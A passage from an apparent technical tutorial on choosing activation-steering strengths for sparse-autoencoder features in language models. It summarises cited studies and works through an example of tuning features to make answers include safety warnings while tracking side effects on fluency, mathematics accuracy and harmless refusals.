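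In SAE-Targeted Steering, Soo and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and chose the strength, α, separately. In principle M could supply the strength too: if a vector of length 1 is predicted to raise the target feature by 0.2, a rise of 4 needs a strength of 20. This would equalise the target features' activations, but not necessarily their effects on behaviour, and the linear prediction could fail at large strengths. Collecting the training data for M is also slow and has to be repeated for each layer. When Soo and colleagues did their work, public versions of M existed only for layer 12 of the two Gemma models.

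Their own method, Feature Guided Activation Additions, targets several features at once and scored 0.47 in the 2B model and 0.40 in the 9B model. Louapre fitted the strengths of eight features directly to output quality and gained little over using one feature, so fitting more strengths doesn't guarantee a better result.

### Strengths that change with the prompt or token

A fixed strength can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another. Suppose three prompts give a behaviour probabilities of 5, 50 and 95 percent. Steering that adds 4 to the log-odds raises these to 74, 98 and 99.9 percent. The prompts keep their order, but the gap between the lowest and highest shrinks from 90 percentage points to about 26.

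Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, studied this flattening with inferences that people draw to different degrees. (The author is not the Cho of CorrSteer.) For example, people often infer "not all" from "some" but rarely infer "not hot" from "warm". Cho sorted 121 such word pairs into five grades and built one steering vector that points from the literal reading towards the inferred one. Uniform steering used the same strength for every pair, while graded steering used the largest strength for the top grade and the smallest for the bottom.

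Both kinds of steering made the inferred reading more common in Llama 3, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo. Under uniform steering, a pair's preference for the inferred reading had almost no correlation with its preference before steering (−0.02 to 0.05). Under graded steering, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.39.

This supports the idea that uniform strength can erase differences between inputs, but it is weak evidence for adaptive steering of text. Cho shifted stored representations of sentences and checked whether each was closer to the literal or the inferred version, without generating any answers or using SAE features. A larger shift towards the inferred version brings a sentence closer to it almost by construction. Because the grades came from outside the model, the experiment also doesn't show that a model's own state can be used to tell how much steering a prompt needs.

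One way to adapt the strength during generation would be to push each prompt only as far as the target:

α(x) = (T − B(x)) / m, or zero if B(x) is already above T

Here B(x) is the behaviour's log-odds on prompt x without steering, and T is the target log-odds. With an effect m of 0.5 per unit and a target of 50 percent, a prompt that starts at 1 percent needs a strength of 9.2, one at 27 percent needs 2.0, and one at 60 percent needs no steering. For a single-token choice, one extra run of the model gives B(x). For refusals or tone, estimating B(x) takes several full answers or a trained classifier. The effect m also varies between prompts.

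Clamping already adapts to each token, because the change it makes shrinks as the feature's activation rises. But it adjusts only for that activation, not for how close the model is to the intended behaviour. Cho and colleagues propose varying the strength by position, so that features for a reasoning task act only at the decisive steps, but they leave this to future work.

### A combined procedure

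A developer can combine these rules, using measurements that take little compute to narrow the range before running any compute-heavy tests. Suppose a developer wants a model to add a safety warning to 40 percent of its answers instead of 10 percent. There are three candidate features, A, B and C, in a layer with a residual norm of 20, and all decoder directions have length 1.

To find features with little effect, the developer adds each one at a strength of 10, which is half the norm and the largest push she is willing to use. She uses the KL divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities move, and gets 0.80 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.01 for C. She drops C because it moves them less than random directions of the same length, which average 0.02. She could use the output score instead if the goal were a particular word. Decoder geometry could at most suggest which candidates to test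 first.

**Test at common distances.** She runs A and B at strengths of 4, 7 and 10 on the same 200 prompts.

| Feature | Unsteered | Strength 4 | Strength 7 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 16% | 33% | 62% |
| B | 10% | 11% | 19% | 44% |

For both features, the 40 percent target lies between strengths 7 and 10, so she interpolates. She first converts the rates to log-odds, because these are usually closer to a straight line. For A, the log-odds are −0.71 at strength 7 and 0.49 at strength 10. The target, −0.41, is a quarter of the way between them, which gives a strength of 7.8. The same calculation for B gives 9.6. If neither interval had contained the target, she would have needed another test, because extrapolation is unsafe when a curve has a plateau or a peak.

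She checks quality and off-target effects by testing the chosen strengths on 200 new prompts, questions with known answers, and a set of harmless requests.

| Measure | Unsteered | A at 7.8 | B at 9.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a warning | 10% | 41% | 39% |
| Fluency (0 to 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Mathematics accuracy | 80% | 78% | 66% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 15% | 5% |

The main effects match. With 200 prompts, each warning rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the gap between 41 and 39 percent means nothing. The side effects don't match: A makes the model refuse five times as many harmless requests, and B costs it 14 points in mathematics. If uᵢ is a feature's side effect per unit of strength, a strength of T/mᵢ produces a side effect of

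T · uᵢ / mᵢ

if both responses are roughly linear. Two features matched on the main effect have equal side effects only if the ratio uᵢ/mᵢ is the same for both. Lowering B's strength would protect the mathematics score but lose some of the warnings, because one number can't control two outcomes. The developer has to decide which damage matters less, so a tutoring product might use A and a general assistant B.

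She might also try both features together at half strength, hoping for the full main effect with half of each side effect. In this example, half strength gives much less than half the effect, because both curves steepen as the strength rises. If she interpolates in the first table and adds the two shifts in log-odds, she can expect warnings in only about 20 percent of answers. The real figure could be higher or lower if the features interact, so she would need to test the pair together, scaling both half strengths by the same factor and trying two or three such factors.

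The main tests use three strengths instead of 15, so they need a fifth as many answers as a full sweep on the same prompts. If 100 features pass the screening, testing each on 200 prompts at three strengths still requires 60,000 answers. A first pass with 50 prompts would reduce this to 15,000, but a measured rate of 40 percent would then have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.
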